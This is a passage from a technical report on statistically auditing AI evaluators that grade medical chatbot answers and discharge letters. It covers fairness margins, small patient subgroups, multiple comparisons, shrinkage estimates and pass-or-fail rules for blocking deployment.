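The number 0.80 means something different in each row. Four-fifths of a sensitivity of 75 percent is 60 percent, a drop of 15 points. The corresponding false negative rate of 25 percent can rise only to 31 percent before it exceeds the limit of 1.25, a drop in sensitivity of about 6 points. Showing equivalence for the false negative rate therefore takes a larger sample, because the claim is stricter. In a study of colorectal cancer with 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients, Watson and colleagues calculated that the power to show equivalence was high for sensitivity and essentially zero for the false negative rate.

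Setting the margin as a ratio of rejection rates gives developers an easy way to make an evaluator look fair. If the evaluator rejects 90 percent of unacceptable answers for one group and 75 percent for the other, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the margin. Yet it misses 10 percent of unacceptable answers for the first group and 25 percent for the second, a rate 2.5 times as high. An audit should state the margin in percentage points, or at least show which rates it would allow.

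The margin of 0.80 comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer may be investigated if it selects people from one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most selected group. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticizes computer scientists for taking the number out of its legal context and building it into fairness software, which uses it to decide cases rather than to flag them for investigation.

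Watson and colleagues accept this criticism and use 0.80 only so that others can compare their results. Their example shows how lax that limit would be in medicine: a model that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another has a ratio of exactly 0.80, but misses 19 more cancers in the second group. They suggest that clinicians think in numbers of missed cancers. If at most five more missed cancers per 100 are acceptable, the lower limit should be 90/95, or about 0.95. With the default assumptions, this margin would raise the requirement from 1,230 patients to about 23,000. If the model's sensitivity were 95 percent instead of 75, about 3,700 would be enough.

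Some researchers derive the margin from disagreement among humans. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it as a fraction of the variability among human annotators. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, test whether a model can replace one member of a panel of annotators. With panels of three, the largest acceptable loss of agreement is 10 percent of the existing disagreement:

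margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among humans)

The agreement measure corrects for chance, as kappa does. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88 percent of the models that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate.

This method is sensible for deciding whether an evaluator is good enough overall, but poor for setting a fairness margin. If clinicians' agreement is 0.8 on answers for English speakers and 0.4 on answers for Spanish speakers, the acceptable loss is 0.02 for the first group and 0.06 for the second. The standard would be loosest for the patients whose care clinicians find hardest to judge. The figure of 100 items also covers only one test, so an auditor who tests eight patient groups separately needs about 100 items from each.

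### The smallest gap that a small group can reveal

For some groups, a hospital will never have hundreds of unacceptable answers. Auditors can instead calculate the smallest gap they could detect with the cases available.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose method depends on the group's size. Auditors first count favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an ordinary large-sample interval for the gap in favorable-decision rates. If any count is smaller, they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates that assumption with the counts, and simulates many values of the gap. In either case, they report a disparity if the 95 percent interval excludes zero.

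Ferrara and colleagues then calculated the least extreme result that would count as a disparity. They studied models that make decisions about people, for example by predicting income or reoffending. For an evaluator, the unfavorable decision could be rejecting an answer.

| Answers rejected across all patients | Rejections needed in the small group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
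| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35 |

In the last row, the test could never detect that the evaluator rejects a group's answers too often if the group has fewer than 35 answers, even if the evaluator rejected every one. Ferrara and colleagues call this the no-power zone. Their test assumes equality until the data contradict it, so a group in this zone always gets the result "no statistically significant violation", which must not count as a pass.

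The table gives the result that auditors would have to observe, and a true gap of the same size will often produce a less extreme one. If the evaluator's true rejection rate for a small group is 60 percent, it will reject six or more of ten answers only 63 percent of the time. For planning, auditors need the true gap that a test would usually detect. When the comparison group is very large, the formula that Singh and colleagues give simplifies to:

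smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.80 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

Here n is the number of relevant cases in the small group and q is the evaluator's true rate in that group. The factor 2.80 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection. The table assumes a specificity of 90 percent for everyone outside the group.

| Unacceptable answers in the small group | Smallest gap usually detected | Specificity in the group at that point |
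|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 59% |
| 50 | 18 points | 72% |
| 100 | 12 points | 78% |
| 200 | 8 points | 82% |
| 500 | 4 points | 86% |

The first row is approximate because the formula relies on large samples. An audit report could give the detectable gap beside each group's result. "No difference found, and we could have detected a gap of 31 points" is far more informative than "no difference found".

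### Intersecting groups and repeated comparisons

Groups shrink quickly when auditors combine attributes. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a random sample of 511 patients from a kidney study, with about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. If half of the Black patients are women, 20 remain. If each woman asks a chatbot one question and 28 percent of the answers are unacceptable, as at the Mayo Clinic, the auditor has five or six unacceptable answers for measuring the evaluator's specificity for Black women. Even if there are six and the evaluator rejects them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 39 percent.

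More groups also mean more comparisons, and each one can produce a false positive. If an evaluator treats all groups equally and auditors make k independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Comparisons | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 29 | 77% |

The last row matches the number of subgroups in the breast-screening study, which did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The 77 percent is only a rough estimate for that study because its subgroups overlap, with each woman grouped by age, ethnicity and type of X-ray machine.

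The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. The Holm correction, used in the earlier identity-swap example, is slightly less strict. Both make real gaps harder to find. With 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires almost twice as many cases in each group to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting the same gap.

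Equivalence tests have the opposite problem when a hospital requires the evaluator to pass in every group. If an evaluator treats ten groups equally and has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, it will pass all ten only 11 percent of the time, assuming the tests are independent. For an 80 percent chance of passing all ten, each test needs a power of about 98 percent, which takes about 1.8 times as many cases. With a margin of 5 points and a specificity of 90 percent, each group then needs about 1,110 unacceptable answers instead of 617.

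This stricter requirement needs no Bonferroni correction, because an evaluator that is unfair to even one group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that group's test. The correction becomes necessary if the developer tests many groups and advertises those where the evaluator passed. If the true gap is exactly at the margin in 20 groups, the evaluator could pass in one by luck, and the developer could present that group as proof of fairness. Auditors should therefore list every group and margin before the test and report all the results, including those for groups too small to support a conclusion.

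## What can be done when a subgroup is too small

Some groups stay small even in large datasets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of them were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of age, sex and race, eight had fewer than ten patients. Auditors have six main ways to learn more about such groups, and each depends on an assumption.

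| Remedy | Benefit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | More clinician labels from the group | The hospital has more of the group's answers to label |
| Pooling across hospitals | More of the group's patients | The evaluator makes similar errors in every hospital |
| Identity swaps | Any suitable case can test the group's label | The bias comes from the stated identity |
| Synthetic cases | As many cases as auditors want | The cases resemble the group's real ones |
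| Evaluator grades combined with clinician labels | Narrower intervals from the same labels | Clinicians label a random sample |
| Borrowing strength | Steadier estimates | The group resembles the others |

### Finding more real cases

A sample that is large enough for the whole population can be far too small for a minority. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* calculates that, with 795 patients, the uncertainty intervals around a kidney-injury model's risk estimates would average 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. Oversampling corrects this by collecting more labels from the small group than its share of the population would provide.

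Suppose clinicians can label 600 answers, and 5 percent of the hospital's answers are for Vietnamese speakers. For the table, also suppose that the evaluator agrees with clinicians about 90 percent of the time in both groups.

| Answers labeled | 95% margin for the gap between groups | 95% margin for overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 for Vietnamese speakers, 570 for others | ±11.0 points | ±2.4 points |
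| 300 for each | ±4.8 | ±3.2 |

Sampling the same number of cases from each group more than halves the margin of error for the gap between groups, but it makes the overall figure less precise. Auditors must also weight the overall figure so that Vietnamese speakers again count for 5 percent. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that auditors can fix the number of labels per group in advance, provided they choose the cases at random within each group.

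Hospitals with too few cases can pool them, but even the pooled data may be too small. The diabetes data came from 130 US hospitals over ten years. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 from 73,988 of these admissions, and it included six Hispanic women over 80. This implies only about 90 admissions of such women among the 73,988. If a chatbot had answered one question for each of those 90 admissions, and 10 percent of its answers were unacceptable, auditors would have about nine answers for measuring the evaluator's specificity.

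Pooling can also create a false gap. Suppose the evaluator rejects 95 percent of unacceptable answers at one hospital and 80 percent at another, with no difference between language groups at either. If the second hospital supplies 90 percent of the unacceptable answers for Vietnamese speakers but only half of those for everyone else, the pooled rates are 81.5 percent for Vietnamese speakers and 87.5 percent for everyone else. Auditors should therefore compare the groups within each hospital and then combine the differences. The hospitals also need to use the same model, prompt and labeling rules.

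Identity-swap tests don't require many patients from the subgroup, because auditors can add "Vietnamese speaker" to any suitable case. A hospital with 12 Vietnamese-speaking patients can still test 300 pairs. But these tests find only bias that the label triggers.

### Synthetic cases

In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on a test dataset and used it to create extra cases for small groups. These cases gave better estimates of a prediction model's true performance than the few real cases did. The generator learned only from the original test data, so it added no new information. It helped by applying patterns from the whole dataset to the small group, which works only if the patterns hold there. The study used tabular data, not clinical text. A language model that writes cases about Vietnamese speakers may rely on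 stereotypes, so clinicians who treat such patients should check the cases.

Thousands of synthetic variants are also not thousands of independent patients. Suppose auditors write 20 cases and a model turns each into 500 versions with different names, ages and phrasing. If the evaluator misunderstands a drug in one case, it will probably repeat the mistake in most of the 500 versions. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on versions of the same case, the 10,000 versions carry about as much information as 40 independent cases:

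10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.5) = 39.9

Adding more versions would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 20 / 0.5, or 40.

Repeated measurements of real people cause the same problem. Herlihy and colleagues compared speech-recognition errors by race and sex in 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence (p < 0.001) that particular combinations of race and sex had an effect beyond the separate effects of each. The data no longer supported that conclusion once they averaged each speaker's clips before testing.

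A statistically significant result can also depend on which evaluator produced it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated 3.2 million mental health prompts from 518 invented patients and 48 writing styles. Three models produced 29,256 answers to some of the prompts, and four models produced about 684,000 evaluations of those answers. Three of the evaluators recorded whether each answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeking medical care, or getting tests or seeing a specialist.

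The average kappa between these evaluators was only 0.118. Two of them, Llama and OLMo, agreed on 97.6 percent of verdicts about tests and specialists, but their kappa was zero because almost all the verdicts were "no". Liu and colleagues also give an example in which two evaluators' verdicts on the same answers gave opposite results, both statistically significant. Prompts that lacked detail led to more advice to seek care than detailed prompts did according to OLMo's verdicts, but to less according to Qwen's.

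The clearest contradiction is therefore about writing style. The abstract also mentions significant differences by gender and race, but the paper reports none in the treatment verdicts. Before the grading, the researchers removed answers that were too similar to those for other versions of the same prompt, which may have exaggerated the differences. The models were also small, at most about 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues recommend using several evaluators and publishing how well they agree. That would reveal which results depend on the choice of evaluator, but not which evaluator was right, because that requires clinicians' labels.

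### Combining evaluator grades with a few clinician labels

A hospital may have only 30 clinician labels for a group but hundreds of answers that the evaluator has graded. Comparing groups on those raw grades is unsafe, even when the evaluator agrees well with humans. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons with no true difference between groups. A sound test should raise a false alarm in 5 percent of these comparisons. In one set of simulations with pass-or-fail verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, tests on the raw verdicts raised false alarms about 37 percent of the time. With ratings from 1 to 5, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. This is probably because high agreement leaves little random variation, so even a small bias toward one group looks statistically significant.

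Arawjo also gives a real example, with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average score from six evaluators agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. Tests on the evaluators' raw scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier, used 30 human-scored essays per topic and also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays, the corrected test gave a false positive 5 percent of the time.

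Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per group. An estimate from 15 labels can still be very imprecise. The number of labels that the combined data are worth is approximately:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of labeled answers, N is the number of answers the evaluator has graded, and ρ is the correlation between its grades and the clinicians'. The table assumes 1,000 graded answers, of which clinicians would accept 75 percent, and a ρ² of 0.4, the lowest value that Arawjo considers clearly worthwhile. The margins are rough because they rely on a large-sample formula.

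| Clinician labels | Effective labels | 95% margin, labels alone | 95% margin, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | ±21.9 points | ±17.1 points |
| 30 | 49 | ±15.5 | ±12.1 |
| 100 | 156 | ±8.5 | ±6.8 |

The method helps least when the group is tiny. If the evaluator has graded only 40 of the group's answers, 15 clinician labels with the method are about as informative as 20 without it, and clinicians could label all 40 instead. Auditors also need to keep the labeled answers separate from any used to refine the evaluator's prompt, or the evaluator will look more accurate than it is.

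In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 cases, which supports the earlier warning about them. In a demonstration with 20 real cases, a standard 95 percent bootstrap interval contained the true difference 88 percent of the time, and a more elaborate version did so 82 percent of the time. The resampling method described earlier for answer-order tests is therefore unsuitable for small groups. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired differences in pass-or-fail verdicts, such as those in an identity-swap test.

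These corrections estimate how good the chatbot's answers are. To estimate the evaluator's own error rates, auditors can adapt Gao and Gronsbell's method, which was designed for prediction models. Within each group, auditors fit a regression to the labeled cases that predicts the true label from the model's score and facts such as age and insurance. They then use it to estimate the label of every unlabeled case and calculate error rates from these estimates. Gao and Gronsbell tested the method on a model that detects depression from discharge summaries, with 872 labeled and 28,766 unlabeled patients. The method cut the variance of the estimated racial gaps in error rates by at least 43.5 percent, as much as labeling 77 percent more patients would have.

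When a method relies on a wrong statistical assumption, more data can make a wrong estimate look more certain. In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, a competing method assumed a relationship between scores and labels that did not hold. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true gap only about 70 percent of the time with 400 labels and less than 40 percent of the time with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Gao and Gronsbell's own intervals became less reliable when the smallest group had about 40 labels.

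*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels are needed when they are combined with LLM judgments. It accepts replacing human raters only in low-stakes tasks with clear criteria, and keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

A group's observed error rate can be extreme just by chance, especially when the group is small. Statistical models that borrow strength reduce this problem by moving each group's estimate toward the average of all groups. Herlihy and colleagues give a common version, called empirical Bayes:

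estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and σ is the standard error of the group's observed rate. A small group has a large σ, which makes w small and moves the estimate closer to the average.

Suppose the evaluator rejects 90 percent of unacceptable answers on average, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 4 points. For Vietnamese speakers the true rate is 70 percent, and the auditors happen to observe exactly that rate. The table uses the average rate to calculate the sampling variance, σ², as 0.9 × 0.1 / n.

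| Unacceptable answers in the group (n) | Observed rate | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 0.26 | 85% |
| 50 | 70% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 200 | 70% | 0.78 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.95 | 71% |

With 20 answers, the model shrinks a real disadvantage of 20 points to 5. Its 95 percent interval, about 78 to 91 percent, includes the average but not the subgroup's true rate. The exact interval from the 20 answers alone, 46 to 88 percent, excludes the average. A hospital that looked only at the model's result could miss the disadvantage.

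Borrowing strength is still useful because most extreme results in small groups are partly luck. In the diabetes data, empirical Bayes and two related methods were much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. If the true rate for Vietnamese speakers were 90 percent and the auditors observed 70 percent by bad luck, the same calculation would correct most of the error. But it would make the same adjustment if the 70 percent reflected a real disadvantage, so a method that is more accurate on average can still hide a group's disadvantage.

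The regression method that Herlihy and colleagues propose is more selective about which other groups' data it uses. For Hispanic women over 80, it can use results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. In the diabetes data, its intervals were up to 20 percent narrower than the standard ones and remained reliable. But if a problem affects only that specific combination of traits, data from the related groups will pull the estimate in the wrong direction. In the speech-recognition data, Black men had the highest error rates, and the method moved their estimates toward the mean.

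*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines this approach with machine predictions. The method first uses the labeled data to correct the predictions for each group, then moves the group's estimate toward a reference point based on those predictions. This could suit a hospital with many groups and many evaluator grades. However, if the evaluator misjudges one group's answers, that group's reference point may be wrong.

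Auditors can use adjusted estimates to decide which groups most need more labels. They should publish the original counts with these estimates and should not treat an adjusted estimate near the average as evidence that the evaluator is fair to the group.

### Merging small groups or leaving them out

Researchers often merge small groups into a category such as "other" or drop them from the analysis. Suppose an audit puts three groups under "Asian":

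| Group | Unacceptable answers rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 114 of 120 | 95% |
| Indian | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| Hmong | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| "Asian" | 180 of 200 | 90% |

The merged figure looks normal, although the evaluator accepted 8 of the 20 unacceptable answers for Hmong patients. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 418,000 emergency department visits using 26 detailed racial groups and found disparities in clinical risk scores that broad categories had hidden. According to Medical Xpress (2023), differences within a broad category were often larger than those between categories.

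Gao and Gronsbell's depression study also merged groups, comparing White patients with all the others, who made up 27 percent. It found no significant difference in error rates, but this does not show that the model worked equally well for each of the merged groups.

Merging small subgroups is reasonable when clinicians have a specific reason to expect the evaluator to make the same errors in each group, and decide to merge before seeing the results. The audit should still publish the counts for every original group. Leaving a group out is worse, because readers cannot tell whether anyone tested it.

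### Reporting a group that remains too small

If none of these remedies provides enough evidence, the audit should report the group's counts, an exact interval and the verdict "not established". An exact interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count, so it remains valid in small samples. The table adds two smaller groups to the earlier invented example for equivalence tests and keeps its 5-point margin.

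| Patients' language | Unacceptable answers rejected | Exact 95% interval | Equivalent to English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 360 of 400 | 87–93% | Comparison group |
| Spanish | 267 of 300 | 85–92% | Yes |
| Vietnamese | 11 of 12 | 62–99.8% | Not established |
| Somali | 0 of 0 | None | Not established |

Vietnamese speakers have the highest observed rate in the table, but their true rate could be as low as 62 percent. Somali speakers remain in the table to show that the audit found no unacceptable answers to test in that group.

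In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford that predict whether patients will die within a year. They usefully published the numerator and denominator of every subgroup's rate and called results based on fewer than ten patients inconclusive. But they used bootstrap intervals for the models' accuracy, and some had lower limits below zero, even though a rate can't be negative.

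Among cancer inpatients, one model flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors considered high-risk, but none of the 13 involving Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". The bootstrap interval for these men ran from 0 to 0 percent, because resampling 13 misses can only produce misses. The exact interval runs from 0 to 25 percent and overlaps the interval for all patients (18 to 34 percent). Lu and colleagues counted a difference as significant if the intervals did not overlap, so this difference would not have been significant with an exact interval.

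A direct comparison with the other 92 cases gives a p-value of about 0.02, without correcting for the many subgroups tested or for patients who appeared more than once. The gap deserves investigation, but these data do not establish it. A cutoff of ten patients also cannot replace an interval, since this subgroup passed the cutoff with 13 patients and its result was still very uncertain.

The report should also state how many more cases the group needs. Under the assumptions used earlier, showing equivalence within 10 points takes 155 unacceptable answers per group. A hospital that finds 12 a year for Vietnamese speakers would need about 13 years to collect that many. To get an answer sooner, it would have to pool cases with other hospitals.

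## Which results should block deployment

A hospital has to turn an audit's results, some good, some bad and some "not established", into one decision. It can average the results, so that strengths make up for weaknesses, or it can insist that the evaluator meet each critical requirement. The table shows invented percentages for two evaluators that check AI-written discharge letters. The hospital's pass mark is 80 percent.

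| Test | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts unchanged when the criteria are reordered | 97 | 84 |
| Verdicts unchanged when the letter is longer | 95 | 83 |
| Verdicts unchanged when the patient's race changes | 90 | 85 |
| Severe errors caught | 62 | 86 |
| Outdated advice rejected | 91 | 82 |
| Average | 87 | 84 |

Both evaluators pass and A looks better if the pass mark applies to the average, but A fails if it applies to every row, because A misses 38 percent of severe errors. Giving severe errors double weight in the average would change little, since A would still average 83.

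Something similar happened with real evaluators in the German audit by Pakull and colleagues. The version of a Qwen model that missed the fewest serious errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists, probably because it raised many false alarms. Its agreement was 0.52 on a measure that corrects for chance, compared with a median of about 0.84. A hospital that ranked the evaluators by agreement would have put this version last.

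### How medical examinations set pass marks

Medical examiners face the same choice between compensatory standards, which let good marks in one part offset bad marks in another, and conjunctive standards, which require candidates to pass each part. Many examinations combine the two. PACES, a practical examination for physicians in the UK, tests seven skills. MRCP(UK) (2024) requires candidates to pass all seven and also score at least 126 of 168 marks overall. A candidate who only just passed every skill would have 114 marks and would fail. The pass mark is highest for maintaining patient welfare, where a failure could hurt someone. It is 28 of 32, or 88 percent, while the pass marks for the other six skills lie between 58 and 69 percent.

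Must-pass rules have a statistical weakness. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, discuss examinations made up of short simulated tasks called stations. Some examiners fail anyone who fails one particular "killer station", which Homer and Russell consider hard to defend because a verdict from a single station is unreliable. They also cite a study in which expert judges rejected the opposite extreme, letting a few excellent stations make up for any number of bad ones. A common compromise is to require both a minimum total score and a minimum number of stations passed.

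UK medical schools offer another compromise. According to *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine*, they mostly let high marks make up for low ones within an assessment but not between assessments, so a student cannot fail because of a single question. An evaluator audit can use the same rule. One missed overdose among 200 need not block deployment, but a high miss rate should, even if the evaluator is excellent at ignoring answer length.

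The UK licensing exam for doctors who trained abroad shows how much the position of a threshold matters. Until 2024, candidates had to pass at least 10 of 16 stations and reach a minimum total score. The required number of stations now varies with their difficulty. Examiners plot each candidate's total score against the number of stations passed, fit a line, and read off how many stations a candidate exactly at the pass mark would typically pass. Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, analyzed 32,234 results. Under the new rule, 5.9 percent of candidates reached the total score but passed too few stations. The old rule would have failed 10.6 percent in this way.

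A limit for an evaluator, such as "misses fewer than 5 percent of severe errors", is incomplete until the hospital has settled on the test cases. The limit is easy to meet if every error planted in them is a tenfold overdose, and much harder if some are subtle drug interactions. A hospital that replaces its test cases should check that the new ones are about as difficult as the old.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated how well a rule that students must pass every part of an assessment separates qualified students from unqualified ones. At Heidelberg University, 147 medical students had to pass two written papers and a practical examination. The statistical model implied that about 2.3 percent of students truly fell short in at least one part. The rule would fail 82 percent of these students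 at the first attempt, but only 36 percent of all the students it failed would be unqualified. Students could retake each part twice, and if nobody learned anything between attempts, the rule would ultimately fail only 47 percent of the unqualified students.

Retesting an evaluator weakens a blocking rule. If an evaluator exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, three independent attempts give it a 14 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95³).

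### What MedJUDGE requires at each tier

MedJUDGE is mostly a must-pass framework. Li, Akhtar and colleagues advise hospitals to begin with low-risk uses and move up a tier only after meeting every requirement of the current one. The table summarizes their main requirements.

| Requirement | Tier A: research | Tier B: indirect effect on patients | Tier C: direct effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
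| Order, format and length tests | Pass all three | Pass all three | Pass all three |
| Safety tests (demographic bias, severity and others) | Where feasible | An untested critical dimension blocks deployment | All dimensions, with outside review |
| Highest error rate for the whole system | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Action above that rate | Report it | Use more varied models, use fewer evaluators in sequence, or have people check flagged cases | Redesign the system and have people check all safety-critical output |
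| Tests with manipulative text | None | Instructions hidden in the text | Full range of attacks |
| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists from several sites | Several institutions, with replication |

The order, format and length tests have pass marks, and failing any of them blocks deployment at every tier. The safety tests have no pass marks, and for Tiers B and C the rule only forbids deploying an evaluator while a critical dimension remains untested. If a test for demographic bias showed that an evaluator rejected sound advice twice as often when the patient was Black, the rule, read literally, would not block deployment, because the dimension had been tested. A test with ten cases would also satisfy it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues surely do not intend this, but a hospital has to set the missing limits and sample sizes itself.

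The list of critical dimensions is also unclear, because the paper rates them in two tables that disagree about severity.

| Dimension | Rating in the table of past testing | Rating in the table of safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Critical | Critical |
| Favoritism toward related models | Critical | Critical |
| Severity of errors | High | Critical |
| Stability over time | High | High |
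| Differences between specialties | High | High |

If severity is rated only "high", a hospital could deploy a Tier B evaluator without checking whether it treats an overdose as worse than a spelling mistake. For Tier C, the paper's summary chart requires tests of all dimensions, but the text requires only the critical ones before deployment. It is safer to treat severity as critical in both tiers and to require all five tests in Tier C.

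The limits on the error rate do not fill these gaps, because an overall error rate is an average and can hide the errors that matter most. If 4 percent of a chatbot's answers are unacceptable, an evaluator that accepts every answer is wrong only 4 percent of the time and meets the 5 percent limit for Tier C. The Mayo Clinic evaluator, which disagreed with physicians on 6.6 percent of exchanges, would exceed that limit. Li, Akhtar and colleagues derived the 30 percent limit from disagreement among physicians, tightened it for the higher tiers, and describe all three limits as preliminary.

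### A complete blocking condition

A usable blocking condition has to settle every choice that someone could otherwise make after seeing the results. The table gives an example for an evaluator that would approve AI-written discharge letters without a clinician reading them.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Dimension | Missed severe errors |
| Groups | English-, Spanish- and Vietnamese-speaking patients, tested separately |
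| Test cases | Letters for different patients, each with one planted error that two clinicians rated as severe |
| Measure | Share of these letters that the evaluator accepts in a single run |
| Margin | Less than 5 percent |
| Confidence level | 95 percent, using an exact one-sided bound |
| Minimum sample | 234 letters per group |
| Person who decides | The medical director, applying limits that a panel of clinicians and patients set before the test |

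The margin is easier to judge as a number of letters, much as Watson and colleagues suggest counting missed cancers. Suppose the hospital sends 20,000 letters a year and 1 percent contain a severe error. An evaluator that misses 5 percent of those 200 letters lets 10 dangerous ones through each year. The panel has to decide whether 10 is tolerable and write down why. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* likewise asks examiners to document why they chose their method of setting a pass mark. If a new version of the letter-writing model doubles the error rate, the same evaluator will let 20 through, so the panel should reconsider the margin.

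The margin determines the sample size. The minimum of 59 cases calculated earlier allows no misses. With 234 letters, the evaluator can miss up to six and the audit can still show with 95 percent confidence that its true miss rate is below 5 percent. An evaluator with a true miss rate of 2 percent would then have an 81 percent chance of passing. Each group's result falls into one of three ranges.

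| Errors missed, out of 234 | Conclusion | Consequence for that group |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Pass: the true rate is below 5% | The evaluator may approve letters until the model, the prompt or a relevant guideline changes |
| 7–17 | Inconclusive | Clinicians read every letter until a further test, planned in advance, settles the question |
| 18 or more | Failure: the true rate is above 5% | Clinicians read every letter, and any revised evaluator faces new test letters |

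An evaluator that misses 7 of 234 errors has an observed miss rate of 3 percent, which looks acceptable, but its true rate could still be above 5 percent. Examinations normally require a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. The GMC, the UK's medical regulator, adds one standard error of measurement to the combined pass marks of the exam stations, which makes it harder to pass by luck (*Understanding your results*).

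If the hospital wants the option of a second test after an inconclusive result, it also has to plan for that test in advance. One simple method is to split the permitted 5 percent risk of a lucky pass equally between the two tests. To pass the first test, the evaluator could then miss at most five errors instead of six.

An evaluator can also meet a single overall condition while missing many errors of one type. If 40 of the 234 letters omit an allergy and all six misses are among them, the evaluator passes while missing 15 percent of omitted allergies. Clinicians should therefore name the types of error that need their own limit. An evaluator could also meet the condition by rejecting every letter, so the hospital should also require it to accept a minimum share of sound letters, for example 90 percent.

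Published results suggest that a 5 percent limit would be hard to meet. Even the best Qwen model in the German audit missed about 10 percent of serious errors, so it would have failed. Omissions are a bigger obstacle. The best fact-checking method described earlier missed about 40 percent of critical omissions. A hospital should count omissions as severe errors, but it may then find that no available evaluator passes. The hospital could use the evaluator only to check for wrong statements, but clinicians would still have to check each letter for missing facts.

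Ghafouri's results show that small samples can establish a failure more easily than a pass. MedGemma missed four of nine overdoses, so its true miss rate is above 17 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is a clear failure. The other five evaluators missed none, but their true miss rates could be as high as 28 percent, so their results would be inconclusive.

### The cost of requiring every condition

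The chance of passing shrinks with each added condition, just as it does with each added patient group. If a hospital sets five conditions, and a good evaluator has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all five is:

0.8⁵ = 0.33

Two out of three good evaluators would therefore fail to qualify. For a good evaluator to have an 80 percent chance of qualifying, each test needs higher power, which is the chance that a good evaluator passes it.

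| Number of conditions | Chance of passing all, at 80% each | Power needed per test for 80% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 15 | 4% | 98.5% |

The last row shows the effect of applying each of the five conditions separately to three language groups. Results from the same evaluator are unlikely to be fully independent. If an evaluator that does well on one test tends to do well on the others, its chance of passing all five is between 33 and 80 percent.

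Testing more cases makes an acceptable evaluator less likely to fail by chance. In the worked example, raising the number of letters per group from 234 to about 410 would increase the chance of passing from 81 to 96 percent for an evaluator that misses 2 percent of severe errors. An evaluator that misses only 1 percent has a 99 percent chance of passing with 234 letters, and about a 95 percent chance of passing five such tests. Acceptable evaluators are therefore at risk of being blocked mainly when they are close to the limit.

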